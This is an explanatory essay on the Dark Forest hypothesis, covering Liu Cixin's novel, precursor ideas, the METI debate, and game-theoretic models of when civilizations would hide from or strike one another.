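# The Dark Forest hypothesis and whether advanced intelligence leads civilizations to fear and attack one another

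## What is the Dark Forest hypothesis?

The Dark Forest hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. It holds that other civilizations exist, perhaps in great numbers, but keep quiet because revealing their position invites destruction. The name comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters, each trying to make no sound. Earlier writers had suggested that hiding might be prudent. Liu added the idea that killing is also prudent for every civilization, and that any civilization able to reason well about its own survival will realize this. If so, greater intelligence makes civilizations more dangerous to one another.

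### The Fermi paradox

The Dark Forest hypothesis is a response to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the puzzle over lunch in 1950. The solar system is 4.6 billion years old and the universe 13.8 billion, which, as Andrews explains in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, leaves plenty of time for societies on older planets to have settled countless worlds. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) argues that, under modest assumptions about how often civilizations arise, the Galaxy should contain a reasonable number of them, and a single one could spread across it in an astronomically short time. Yet nobody has detected a radio signal or an alien artefact. Some astronomers conclude that there is nobody out there. Others suppose that civilizations destroy themselves early or are too far apart to reach one another. The Dark Forest hypothesis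 is one of the explanations that assume other civilizations exist and attribute the silence to their choices.

### Liu's argument

*The Dark Forest* is the second volume of a trilogy in which Earth awaits an invasion fleet from the planet Trisolaris, due in about four centuries. Liu (2015) begins the argument in *The Dark Forest, Prologue*, where the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests to a younger man, Luo Ji, that he start a new science of "cosmic sociology". Her model is Euclid's geometry, which derives a theory from a few axioms. The first axiom is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Ye expects the mathematics to be cleaner than in human sociology, because interstellar distances hide a society's internal complications and a theorist can treat each civilization as a point.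 The later argument relies heavily on this simplification, which leaves out any history or ethics that could change the result.

By themselves, the axioms lead to competition and little more. Two civilizations that want to survive and grow in a finite universe may eventually come into conflict, but they may also trade or agree on a border. Changkun Ou (2026) proves in *Dark Forest Theory* that the axioms alone do not imply hiding or killing. Ye tells Luo Ji that he will need two more concepts, which she names but leaves him to work out.

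One is the chain of suspicion. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, sets out its steps. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent. Nor can A tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on without end. Goodwill does not stop the regress. As Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, reads the novel, two civilizations may each believe the other to be kind and still not know what the other makes of their own beliefs. People on Earth often cut such doubts short by talking. Between stars a question and its answer can take centuries, and a hostile civilization has every reason to send the same friendly message that a friendly one would. (How far the regress actually drives up fear is a mathematical matter, and depends on how much fear it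 takes to make a civilization shoot.)

The other concept, the technological explosion, is Liu's reason why a strong civilization cannot safely ignore a weak one. Technology can leap ahead in a short time, which makes the weak neighbour a "potential ticking time bomb", in the words of Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*. Ou specifies that the leap has to take far less time than an exchange of messages. A watcher a hundred light-years away who looked at Earth in 1926 would have seen light that left it in 1826, when the world had horses and early steam engines. A weapon launched that same day at nearly the speed of light would arrive about now, on a planet with hydrogen bombs and spacecraft. Because the stronger side never knows how strong the weaker one has become, the weaker side cannot count on being ignored.

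Late in the novel, Luo Ji combines these ideas in a speech, which LitCharts' study guide reproduces in its *Dark Forest Theory Term Analysis*. He compares every civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a forest. Whatever living thing the hunter meets, whether an angel, an infant or a demon, "there's only one thing he can do: open fire and eliminate them". Luo Ji offers this as the explanation of the Fermi paradox.

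By then Luo Ji has already tested the hypothesis. He broadcast the position of an unremarkable star fifty light-years away and went into hibernation, and when he woke two centuries later, someone had destroyed the star. He then rigs nuclear bombs to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, and by implication that of Earth, and threatens to set them off unless the invasion stops. The Trisolarans back down. The plot that made the hypothesis famous therefore depends on two civilizations that have found each other but do not attack, because an attack would expose both to a third party. The truce lasts until the third book. Zhang recounts that the Trisolarans put Luo Ji's "degree of deterrence" at about 90 percent and that of his successor, Cheng Xin, at 10 percent, and attack as soon as she takes over. She does not send the broadcast, but a human ship in deep space does, and unknown civilizations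 destroy first Trisolaris and eventually the solar system.

### Hiding, striking and the claim that everyone must

Writers use the name "Dark Forest" for different things. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) applies it to a scenario in which civilizations hide. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, applies it to the argument that a civilization which detects another should strike at once. There are three claims here, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest:

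- Silence: a civilization does better to conceal where it is.
- Strike: a civilization that finds another does better to try to destroy it.
- Universality: every rational civilization, whatever its biology or morals, reaches both of those conclusions.

The claim that civilizations would stay silent requires the fewest assumptions. If there may be one killer within range and broadcasting brings no great benefit, it makes sense to keep quiet, and a civilization can do that for a billion years without harming anybody. The claim that a civilization would strike first requires more. The weapon has to work, the launch must not expose the attacker to someone more dangerous, and the target must have been likely enough to become a threat to justify the risk. The universal claim is that reasoning itself leads advanced civilizations to fear and attack one another, and an argument that one frightened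 civilization would shoot in a particular situation does not establish it.

Liu's characters assert all three. Zhang sees neorealism in Luo Ji's remark about civilizations that "they're all identical". Neorealism is the school of international relations which holds that states behave alike, whatever their internal politics, because no higher authority governs them. Elsewhere in the novel, Luo Ji calls the Trisolaran invasion "a rational choice" that has nothing to do with good or evil. The books also include a human example, in which five warships, each with some 2,000 people aboard, escape a lost battle, and their commanders separately conclude that their best chance of survival is to attack the others. The scene is effective but odd as evidence for the theory, because the crews share a species and a language and are close enough to talk. Scarce supplies account for much of what happens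 to them, and that has more to do with the second axiom than with the distance between stars.

Zhang's main complaint is that the trilogy associates reason and ruthlessness with survival, and morality with destruction, so that humane characters lose whole worlds and ruthless ones save them. This is a fair warning against treating the novels as an argument that intelligence breeds ruthlessness, because Liu decided how the alien civilizations would behave and therefore which characters would predict it correctly. Liu's own advice, in a postscript to the American edition of the first book, which Discover quotes, is milder. He says we should be "ever vigilant" beyond the solar system and ready to assume the worst of anyone out there, which supports staying silent, but he doesn't recommend attacking.

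Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, uses the same distinction to separate Liu from earlier writers. Smith, an economics blogger, reads David Brin and other science fiction authors of that generation as saying that species hide for fear of one or more exterminators, and thinks this "makes a lot of sense". Liu's version requires every species to be an exterminator. Smith summarizes it as "It's rational for you to become Space Hitler", whereas the older idea was only that you should be afraid of him. In the older version, a few killers may terrorize many civilizations that would never attack anyone, while in Liu's the only peaceful civilizations are perhaps some young and naive ones that do not survive long.

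### Precursors and neighbouring ideas

The fear is much older than the name. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), an April Fools' paper that treats science fiction as astronomical evidence, lists Murray Leinster in 1945 and Greg Bear in 1987 among the writers who used the idea before Liu. In Leinster's story "First Contact", a human ship and an alien ship meet far from home, and neither dares to leave in case the other follows it back. The crews solve the problem by swapping ships. From the 1960s, Fred Saberhagen wrote about Berserkers, machines that roam the Galaxy exterminating life. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, discusses the scientific counterpart, the deadly probes hypothesis, which involves self-replicating probes that were built as weapons or became weapons by accident.

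Brin, an astronomer as well as a novelist, included deadly probes in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of explanations, and pointed out that such probes need to be released only once for the whole Galaxy to go quiet. This explanation doesn't require civilizations to share a reason for killing one another. Bear's novel *The Forge of God* came closest to Liu's imagery, comparing humanity to an infant lost in the woods whose crying draws the wolves. A very similar image now circulates alongside Liu's. ChinaFile's *But Some of Us Are Looking at the Stars* describes Earth as a foolish child who lights a large fire in the dark forest and shouts "I'm here!"

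The Dark Forest hypothesis is easy to confuse with two similar explanations. Under the Berserker hypothesis, probes systematically eliminate civilizations, leaving few or none to find, whereas a dark forest can contain many survivors that have kept quiet. Under the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, advanced civilizations know about Earth and leave it alone so that it can develop undisturbed, not because they are afraid.

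### Games, equilibria and risk

Whether a civilization is better off striking another depends on what the other does. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Navarro and Pereau (2026) analyse several examples from Liu's books in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, including a survival game, a deterrence game and a first contact game. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose civilizations A and B have just located each other, and each must either strike or show restraint. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each cell.

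| | B shows restraint | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both sides stay peaceful, each gets 10. If one strikes a peaceful neighbour, the victim gets 0 and the attacker gets 8, because it will probably survive but has spent resources on the weapon and risked missing and being struck back. If both strike, each gets 4.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two. When both sides show restraint, striking would lower A's payoff from 10 to 8. When both strike, holding back would lower it from 4 to 0. The same is true for B. Ou derives a game with this pair of equilibria from Liu's premises plus some further conditions. The claim that the hunter has "only one thing he can do" would be correct if striking gave the higher payoff whatever the other side did, but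 in this table it does so only when the other side strikes.

A's decision therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If B is equally likely to strike or hold back, A averages 5 from restraint and 6 from striking. Game theorists call the choice with the higher average at even odds risk-dominant (the general definition is more complicated, but reduces to this when both sides have the same two choices and the same payoffs). Here striking is risk-dominant, although both civilizations would prefer peace. A does better to strike whenever it thinks the chance of an attack by B is above one in three. But this result depends on the payoffs. If strikes missed more often, so that attacking a peaceful neighbour were worth 5 instead of 8, striking would average 4.5 and restraint, still at 5, would be risk-dominant.

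In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, two sides that both prefer peace attack because each fears the other will attack first. In 2018 Karim Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact. The game's risk-dominant equilibrium is war, and Dam reports that they warned the lack of communication could lead the players into this trap.

The rival argument is that greater intelligence also helps a civilization understand its surroundings, and that it may learn facts that make restraint the better choice. For example, Jebari and Asker proposed in 2024 that a civilization that finds a single neighbour nearby has reason to infer that there are many more it has not seen, and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking.

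## Do Liu's axioms make hiding rational?

Liu's two axioms concern survival and growth in a finite universe, and neither mentions enemies. In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou works out what else must be true for a civilization to have reason to hide or kill. Ou checked the formal results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The check shows that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but nobody can test whether the assumptions fit the universe while we know of only one civilization.

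### What the axioms leave out

Ou reads the survival axiom to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not, whatever else differs.

Suppose that two civilizations satisfy both axioms, and that each can reliably verify that the other will never strike. Neither has a reason to attack or hide. An attack would use up resources without removing any danger, and hiding would give up whatever they could gain from trade or conversation without making either safer. Ou also describes cases where some power punishes aggressors, where defences stop every attack, and where neighbours live close enough to respond quickly to each other's conduct. Peace can last in all of them, even though resources are finite and survival comes first.

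To get from the axioms to the Dark Forest, Ou adds five conditions:

- No enforcing authority: nobody can punish a civilization that breaks an agreement.
- Unverifiable intentions: no message changes the odds that its sender is hostile.
- Light-speed delay: an exchange of messages takes at least twice as many years as the distance in light-years.
- Technological explosion: within that time a civilization's power can multiply by an unpredictable factor that has no upper limit.
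- First-mover advantage: for at least some combinations of strike success and cost, a civilization that has found another does better to strike than to wait.

The derivation depends on growth having "no upper limit." An earlier version required only that growth be unpredictable, and Ou corrected it in September 2026. If growth varies a great deal but has a ceiling, a sufficiently weak civilization can never become dangerous in time, so a strong one can safely ignore it.

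If any one of the five conditions fails, Ou can construct a case in which hiding or striking is no longer the better choice. Liu's growth axiom is not part of the formal model. Ou suggests informally that competition for resources makes threats more likely, which is plausible, but the proofs don't use this claim.

### The hiding condition

Consider a civilization that nobody has found yet. It can reveal itself, which may bring trade or knowledge, or it can hide, which costs something and lowers the chance of detection. Ou compares the two with these quantities:

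| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λR | Chance of detection if the civilization reveals itself |
| λH | Chance of detection if it hides |
| ρD | Chance of extinction after detection |
| ρ0 | Chance of extinction without detection |
| M | Loss from extinction |
| B | Benefits of contact, which a hidden civilization forgoes |
| C | Cost of hiding |

A civilization that reveals itself collects B and runs the higher risk of detection, so its expected payoff is

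B − [λRρD + (1 − λR)ρ0]M.

If it hides, it pays C and runs the lower risk:

−C − [λHρD + (1 − λH)ρ0]M.

Subtracting the payoff of hiding from the payoff of revealing leaves (B + C) − (λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M. Hiding is therefore better when

(λR − λH)(ρD − ρ0)M > B + C.

The left side is the extra chance of detection, times the extra chance of dying after detection, times the loss from dying. The right side is what the civilization gives up by hiding.

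Suppose that one civilization in ten strikes whatever it finds and that seven strikes in ten succeed. A detected civilization then dies with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 0.01 for a civilization that broadcasts and 0.001 for one that hides, and that an undetected civilization is perfectly safe. (The detection chances are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) Broadcasting then adds 0.009 × 0.07 = 0.00063 to the risk of extinction, or about six in ten thousand. Hiding is therefore the better choice if extinction would be more than about 1,600 times (1 / 0.00063) as bad as the loss of broadcasting's benefits and the effort of hiding combined.

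Liu's survival axiom does not by itself guarantee an M that large. Ou shows that a civilization will always prefer certain survival to certain death if M is just over twice the limit on everything else it can gain or lose. Such a civilization might still accept a six in ten thousand chance of dying for a big enough reward, as mountaineers do. Hiding follows only if "primary need" also means refusing small risks of extinction. Many civilizations would refuse them, but that is a further assumption about their values.

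If M is large, the result is robust. It holds even if the chain of suspicion drives no one to panic, because the figure of 0.07 assumes that only the hostile tenth attacks. If all the others struck too, the risk of death after detection would be 0.7, and the loss from extinction would need to be only about 160 times the benefits and costs. Hiding can still be rational if most strikes fail, whereas the case for shooting first depends heavily on how often strikes succeed. More neighbours strengthen the case for hiding, since each is another possible attacker.

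Hiding loses its advantage if no hostile civilizations exist, or if others will find a civilization whatever it does. It can also lose its advantage if detection makes a civilization safer. Ou assumes that ρD is larger than ρ0, which is reasonable for a civilization whose only threat is strangers. But a civilization that has a 20 percent chance of destroying itself, and only a 15 percent chance of dying once helpful neighbours know about it, should want to be detected. In that case, a larger M strengthens the argument for broadcasting.

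### Silence without a decision, and silence without killing

Civilizations could also be quiet without having reasoned that they should hide. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, proposes that natural selection might act on whole species across the Galaxy. If life is common and meetings between species from different planets often end in extinction, conspicuous species will tend to die out, leaving mostly those that are hard to notice. The survivors may have hidden on purpose, lacked the curiosity to broadcast or travel, or taken a form so unfamiliar that predators failed to recognize them as alive.

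Being conspicuous is not generally fatal on Earth, but Kent explains why space could be different. Habitable planets are probably very far apart, so a predator may have no easy way to find an inhabited one unless its inhabitants give it away. A typical species may have the best chance of keeping its planet if it avoids any fight over it.

But Kent notes that silencing a noisy planet gives other observers a clue that a predator has arrived there. The predator could make its victims appear to have destroyed themselves, but this would become less believable if several neighbours did so in quick succession. If the risk of exposure deters every predator, noisy species survive and there is no selection against them. Kent answers that species would vary in caution, with some attacking, some watching for attackers and some staying at home. Selection would then make conspicuous species rarer without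 eliminating them. Kent admits that this isn't evidently the most likely result, and offers no model of how strong the effect would be.

If Kent is right, a quiet Galaxy would be weak evidence of what intelligent beings conclude about survival, because a species too incurious to build a transmitter would survive the same selection as a brilliant one that had derived Ou's inequality.

The physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera attributes the silence to choice instead. She conjectures in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* that nearly all sufficiently advanced civilizations camouflage their planets for security. They know that aggressive civilizations exist, because nothing guarantees that ethics improve along with technology. Aggressors may eventually destroy themselves, but she points out that they can do a lot of damage first. Her talk *A Solution to the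 Fermi Paradox* (2005) adds that a civilization might need only a few hundred years after its first radio transmissions to learn to hide. Another planet's last television programmes could have reached Earth 200,000 years ago, when nobody here could detect them.

The conjecture is part of a larger proposal that Earth may lie inside the territory of an advanced civilization that protects it, which is closer to the zoo hypothesis than to Liu's hypothesis. The conjecture is also hard to test, because several rival explanations also predict that we will fail to find an advanced civilization. Finding one in plain view would count against it.

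In Gato-Rivera's account, civilizations hide because some others attack, and most of them never need to attack anyone. Yu reaches a similar position from Liu's starting point. *The Dark Forest Rule* (2015) compares Liu's rule with Hobbes's state of nature and ends by revising Liu's rule to "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks", which leaves out killing. Ou's inequality supports the change, since the case for hiding holds even if every non-hostile civilization always shows restraint.

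### Can a civilization hide?

Hiding helps only as far as λH is smaller than λR, and Smith doubts that the difference is large. Interstellar space is nearly transparent, so a civilization can look for its neighbours with a telescope instead of waiting for a radio message. By Smith's rough estimate, seeing centimetre-sized details on a planet ten light-years away would take a telescope array the size of Saturn's orbit, which he rules out. But scientists are already considering using the Sun's gravity as a lens, which might reveal oceans and mountains on planets around other stars, and a civilization could also send probes. Killers as capable as Liu's could inspect every star and destroy what they found without waiting for a broadcast.

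Suppose telescopes find a civilization with probability t whatever it does, so that its choice matters only if they miss it. In the worked case, the difference between λR and λH then shrinks from 0.009 to 0.009 × (1 − t). If telescopes find nine civilizations in ten, the loss from extinction has to be about 16,000 times the benefits and costs before hiding is worthwhile, and if they find every civilization, hiding is useless.

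Waste heat is especially difficult to conceal. Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate away. A civilization that used most of its star's light would glow in the infrared, and the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers search for such a glow. A civilization can stay dim by staying small, but then C includes all the growth it gives up. Under Liu's second axiom, civilizations keep expanding, which makes them harder to hide. Smith allows that fear might stop civilizations from building enormous structures or powerful spaceships, but asks which civilizations would then be able to exterminate others.

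A planet with life is conspicuous long before anyone on it builds a radio. Plants and microbes have kept oxygen in Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, and a distant astronomer could detect it by splitting the planet's light into its component colours. Human astronomers have begun to study other planets this way. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) write in *The Search for Technosignatures* that the James Webb Space Telescope has found candidate signs of life, including a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b. On Earth that gas comes overwhelmingly from marine life, but they call the case for life on K2-18b highly speculative, and a follow-up search for radio signals found no good candidates.

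Centauri Dreams' *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk* (2013) argues that other civilizations would already have analysed Earth's atmosphere in this way and turned their best antennas on it. They would then find Earth's radio noise more easily than if they had to search the whole sky. But oxygen reveals only life, not technology, and anyone more than about a hundred light-years away still sees Earth as it was before radio broadcasting. Earth has survived two billion years of this exposure, which also bears on how many attackers there can be. A young civilization may therefore be able to hide its existence, but not that its planet is alive, unless it can falsify the planet's apparent temperature and air composition, as Gato-Rivera thinks advanced civilizations do. For a civilization that uses much of its star's energy, hiding from a watcher with good telescopes looks nearly impossible.

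### Should humanity transmit?

Humanity has already sent a few deliberate messages to possible alien civilizations, a practice known as METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence). In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake sent a short one from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards M13, a star cluster more than 20,000 light-years away. Gertz (2016), in *Reviewing METI*, reports that Drake meant only to show that it could be done, and later regretted sending the message. In 2017 METI International and Catalonia's Institute of Space Studies sent prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star, 12.4 light-years away. If anybody there heard the message and answered at once, the reply would arrive in the early 2040s, though Benford (2017), in *Whispering At The Stars*, doubts that such signals are effective.

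Douglas Vakoch, who leads METI International, defends the practice in Cato Unbound's *The Importance of Active SETI* (2014). He argues that any civilization able to reach Earth would already know about it. If radio telescopes keep improving for three centuries as they have since the 1930s, they will detect television signals from 500 light-years away, and older civilizations presumably have such instruments already. λR and λH are then almost equal for the listeners who could do harm, so transmitting adds little danger. Vakoch also gives reasons to think B is large. Older civilizations should be better at decoding our messages than we would be at decoding theirs, and if the zoo hypothesis is right, their rules might let them answer a deliberate signal but not stray television signals.

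Critics disagree about how easily other civilizations could already detect Earth. Nautilus' *If ET Calls Think Twice About Answering* cites the astronomer Seth Shostak's 2010 estimate that an antenna the size of Chicago could detect Earth's stray signals from a few hundred light-years away. Gertz replies that Arecibo, which collapsed in 2020, could not have detected them even from the nearest stars, and that Earth is growing quieter as communication moves to cables. A telescope that used an alien star's gravity as a lens could do better, but each one would have Earth in focus at most once in a 13,000-year orbit. Gertz calculates that reliable coverage would take many millions of them.

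In *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (Cato Unbound, 2014), David Brin accuses Vakoch's side of inconsistency, because if everyone has already heard us, there is no reason to shout. Vakoch can answer that listeners may know about Earth and still be waiting for an invitation. But Brin points out that a project called Invitation to ETI has already put an invitation on the web, and that he has made his own appeals on the radio. Listeners close enough to follow our communications have ignored these appeals. Vakoch's case then depends on listeners who would ignore them but respond to a directed beam, and there's no particular reason to expect listeners to behave that way.

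The economist Robin Hanson compares the argument to Pascal's wager in *Pascal's Alien Wager* (Cato Unbound, 2014). One can just as easily imagine aliens who reward a civilization for staying quiet. The existence of some well-informed listeners also doesn't mean that all are well informed. Aliens differ in how far away they are, how hard they listen and how lucky they are, so a strong signal may reach some who would otherwise have missed us, and λR remains larger than λH.

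Hanson also improves on Ou's treatment of benefits. In Ou's inequality, a civilization collects B whether or not anyone hears it, but a useful reply requires a listener. If both the benefit and the danger depend on being heard, the chance of being heard cancels out, and the decision depends on two ratios. The first is the loss from extermination divided by the gain from helpful information, which Hanson puts at 1,000 or more. The second is the chance that a message brings help divided by the chance that it brings destruction, which he puts below 100. Transmitting is a bad idea as long as the first ratio is larger than the second. Kent similarly argues that a message nobody receives is wasted anyway, so the decision should depend on how likely any recipients are to be dangerous.

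These numbers are guesses, and anyone who thinks helpful listeners outnumber killers by ten thousand to one should reach the opposite conclusion. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, decline to give probabilities. They argue that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, because it has had radio for only about a century and any civilization it meets has probably had it for much longer. They also acknowledge that such a civilization could help solve many of our problems. If it could prevent our extinction, Hanson's ratio of 1,000 would be far too high.

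Hanson tries to estimate the acceptable risk in Cato Unbound's *Should humanity shout to the galaxy “We are here!”?* (2014) by considering the radar that scientists used at Arecibo to study asteroids, which was much louder than television. Arecibo cost about $10 million a year and spent around 2 percent of its time transmitting, so the transmissions cost roughly two billionths of world income. Assuming that people spend about as much on radar as it is worth, he concludes that using it indefinitely would not be worthwhile if it raised the chance of extermination by even one in a billion. Gertz is less worried about radar because its beam is narrow and there is rarely a nearby star behind the target, whereas METI aims at nearby stars on purpose.

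Given what we know now, the case against aiming powerful signals at nearby stars seems stronger to me than the case for it, because the possible harm is irreversible and we could still get the main benefit if we waited.

Vakoch notes that waiting also has a drawback, since each year we wait delays any reply by a year. But astronomers are learning quickly about other planets, and a later generation could make this decision with better evidence.

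Researchers also disagree about who should decide whether to transmit. Hanson observes that if anyone with a transmitter may use it, the people most optimistic about aliens will transmit first, whatever everyone else thinks. Existing guidelines don't prevent this. Under *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), scientists who detect a signal should not reply before international consultations, but the protocols explicitly exclude messages sent before any detection. Gertz thinks the same restraint must surely apply to those messages. Vakoch reports that the responsible committee of the International Academy of Astronautics voted three times against calling for consultation on them, and Brin replies that METI supporters had packed the meetings. Vakoch agrees that anyone planning to transmit has a duty to encourage international discussion, but he objects to requiring approval from a body such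 as the United Nations, because it is unlikely to take up the question before anyone has found life beyond Earth.

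## When does it pay to strike a civilization one has found?

When hiding fails and two civilizations know about each other, they face a danger that the economist Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can foresee this and so has a reason to shoot even sooner, which the burglar can also foresee. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He was writing about nuclear forces, and most of the mathematics now applied to alien civilizations comes from that setting.

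### The Hobbesian trap

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply a game between the United States and the Soviet Union to first contact. The earlier illustration shows why such a game can be a Hobbesian trap. A civilization that strikes a peaceful neighbour by mistake loses 2, getting 8 instead of 10, while one that trusts a neighbour who then attacks loses 4, getting 0 instead of 4. War is risk-dominant whenever trusting a hostile neighbour brings a greater loss than attacking a peaceful one.

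The superpowers had ways out of this trap. They could talk, spy on each other and count each other's missiles, and submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack made striking first less attractive. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that civilizations on different stars could not talk. They rely on a view in the philosophy of language that words get their meaning from how people use them in context. On this view, someone can learn an unknown language from scratch only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. Civilizations exchanging radio signals would share no surroundings, and each reply might take centuries. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that "our risk dominant strategy is to attack first", though Dam notes that they also think it might be premature to infer that we ought to attack. Their more modest practical advice is that anyone who learns where another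 civilization lives should be careful about sharing the location, because knowing it would itself be dangerous.

The argument about translation may be correct, but the trap would remain even if both sides understood each other perfectly and one promised not to attack. With the payoffs above, a civilization wants the other side to hold back whether it plans to keep the peace (10 instead of 0) or to strike (8 instead of 4). It would make the same promise in either case, so the other side couldn't tell from the promise which it planned.

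The philosopher Steven Firth thinks this is the wrong model for first contact. *Place Your Bets* (Koberlein, 2023) explains his view that civilizations fall into the trap when they care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about what they could gain. Firth expects the gains from contact to be very large and any species with advanced technology to have learned to cooperate. In the illustration, raising the value of mutual peace from 10 to 13 is enough to make restraint risk-dominant. But a civilization that puts survival first won't accept more danger in return for knowledge or trade, so Firth's answer works only for civilizations that reject Liu's first axiom. His point about cooperation is also open to doubt, because people who cooperate well with one another have often treated outsiders badly.

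Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, keep the same payoffs but dispute the probability of an attack. They argue that both sides should think an attack unlikely, so neither has a reason to launch one. With the illustrative numbers, "unlikely" means a probability below one in three. We can't tell whether real civilizations would be above or below such a threshold without knowing where the payoffs come from.

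### The threshold for striking

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou derives the payoffs from the chance that a weapon works. Two civilizations have located each other, and each can strike or wait. A strike by either one succeeds with probability q. The probability that the other side strikes is r, the loss from extinction is M, and the loss from carrying out a strike is K.

A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and the strike succeeds, so its expected payoff is

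−rqM.

A civilization that strikes pays K. If its strike fails, which happens with probability 1 − q, the target now knows who attacked it and strikes back, again succeeding with probability q. The expected payoff is

−(1 − q)qM − K.

Striking is better when (1 − q)qM + K is smaller than rqM. Dividing both by qM gives the threshold:

r > r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

The faintest suspicion is not enough to justify an attack, however bad extinction would be. As M grows, the term K/(qM) shrinks towards zero, but r* never falls below 1 − q. A failed attack can also lead to extinction, so a larger M makes both choices worse in the same proportion. With weapons that work seven times in ten, a civilization that cares only about survival should still wait if it thinks its chance of being attacked is below 30 percent.

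The other side's choice depends partly on what it expects. Suppose a share π of civilizations, the base threat, always strikes, and the rest strike only when it is better for them. If all the rest strike, r is 1, and striking is the right reply when r* is below 1. If none of the rest strike, r is π, and waiting is the right reply when π is no higher than r*. When both conditions hold (π ≤ r* < 1), mutual striking and mutual restraint are both equilibria.

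To see which is risk-dominant, suppose the non-hostile civilizations are equally likely to strike or wait. Then r = π + (1 − π)/2, or (1 + π)/2. For a very large M, striking is the better reply when 1 − q is below that figure, which is the same as

q > (1 − π)/2.

The table gives the probability that a civilization dies, depending on what it and its non-hostile neighbours do, when the base threat is one in ten and a strike takes almost no resources.

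| Strike success q | Threshold r* | It strikes | It waits, they wait | It waits, they are at even odds | It waits, they strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.070 | 0.385 | 0.700 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.523 | 0.950 |

At q = 0.4, both equilibria exist, but waiting is slightly safer at even odds (a risk of 0.220, against 0.240 for striking), so restraint is risk-dominant. At q = 0.7, both still exist, and waiting carries a third of the risk of striking if a civilization trusts its neighbour to wait. If it can't tell what the neighbour will do, striking is much safer. At q = 0.95, peace is no longer an equilibrium. The hostile tenth alone makes waiting twice as dangerous as striking, so every civilization strikes even if it knows that no one else is acting out of fear.

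With this base threat, striking becomes risk-dominant at q = 0.45, and peace stops being an equilibrium above q = 0.9. The Hobbesian trap lies between these values, where peace is possible and would leave both civilizations better off, but neither can safely count on it. How easily peace breaks down varies within this range. At q = 0.7, it breaks down once more than 22 percent of non-hostile civilizations would strike.

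Nobody knows what q would be between stars. An attacker would have to destroy the target's planet or planets, and perhaps colonies it has never seen, or at least leave too little for the target to strike back. But a projectile moving at nearly the speed of light gives almost no warning. In Ou's model, q is the balance between attack and defence. Political scientists have long treated that balance as a main influence on how dangerous the security dilemma becomes, where one side's defences frighten the other.

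### Why even odds matter

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave an argument for testing each choice against even odds, even though a civilization might have good reason to expect peace. Ou checked the argument for this game in Lean. Suppose each side has only a slightly inaccurate estimate of q. With π at 0.1, a civilization that puts q above 0.9 will strike whatever it expects the other to do. One whose estimate is just below 0.9 must allow for a good chance that the other's estimate is above 0.9, and that is enough to make it strike too. A civilization with a slightly lower estimate can predict this and also strikes, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates. Similar reasoning starts from the low values of q at which an attack is pointless and leads civilizations with successively higher estimates to hold back. The two lines of reasoning meet at 0.45, where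 a civilization thinks its neighbour is equally likely to have a higher estimate and strike or a lower one and hold back.

This is the best argument that two peaceful civilizations would end up fighting, because it needs only a little uncertainty and no malice. But it assumes that each side knows how the other ranks the outcomes, and knows that the other knows. Civilizations that cannot verify anything about each other's intentions would have trouble establishing that shared knowledge. Ou also has to allow negative values of q to create a region where waiting is always right, though strikes that use up more resources than they could possibly save would also create one.

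### Who shoots first

The payoff from striking in Ou's model doesn't contain r, so the model in effect assumes that the attacker always hits before the other side can launch. That assumption matters a great deal when weapons spend years in flight. A strike protects a civilization only if it prevents a later launch. It can't stop weapons that are already on their way, and if the other side was never going to launch, it only invites retaliation.

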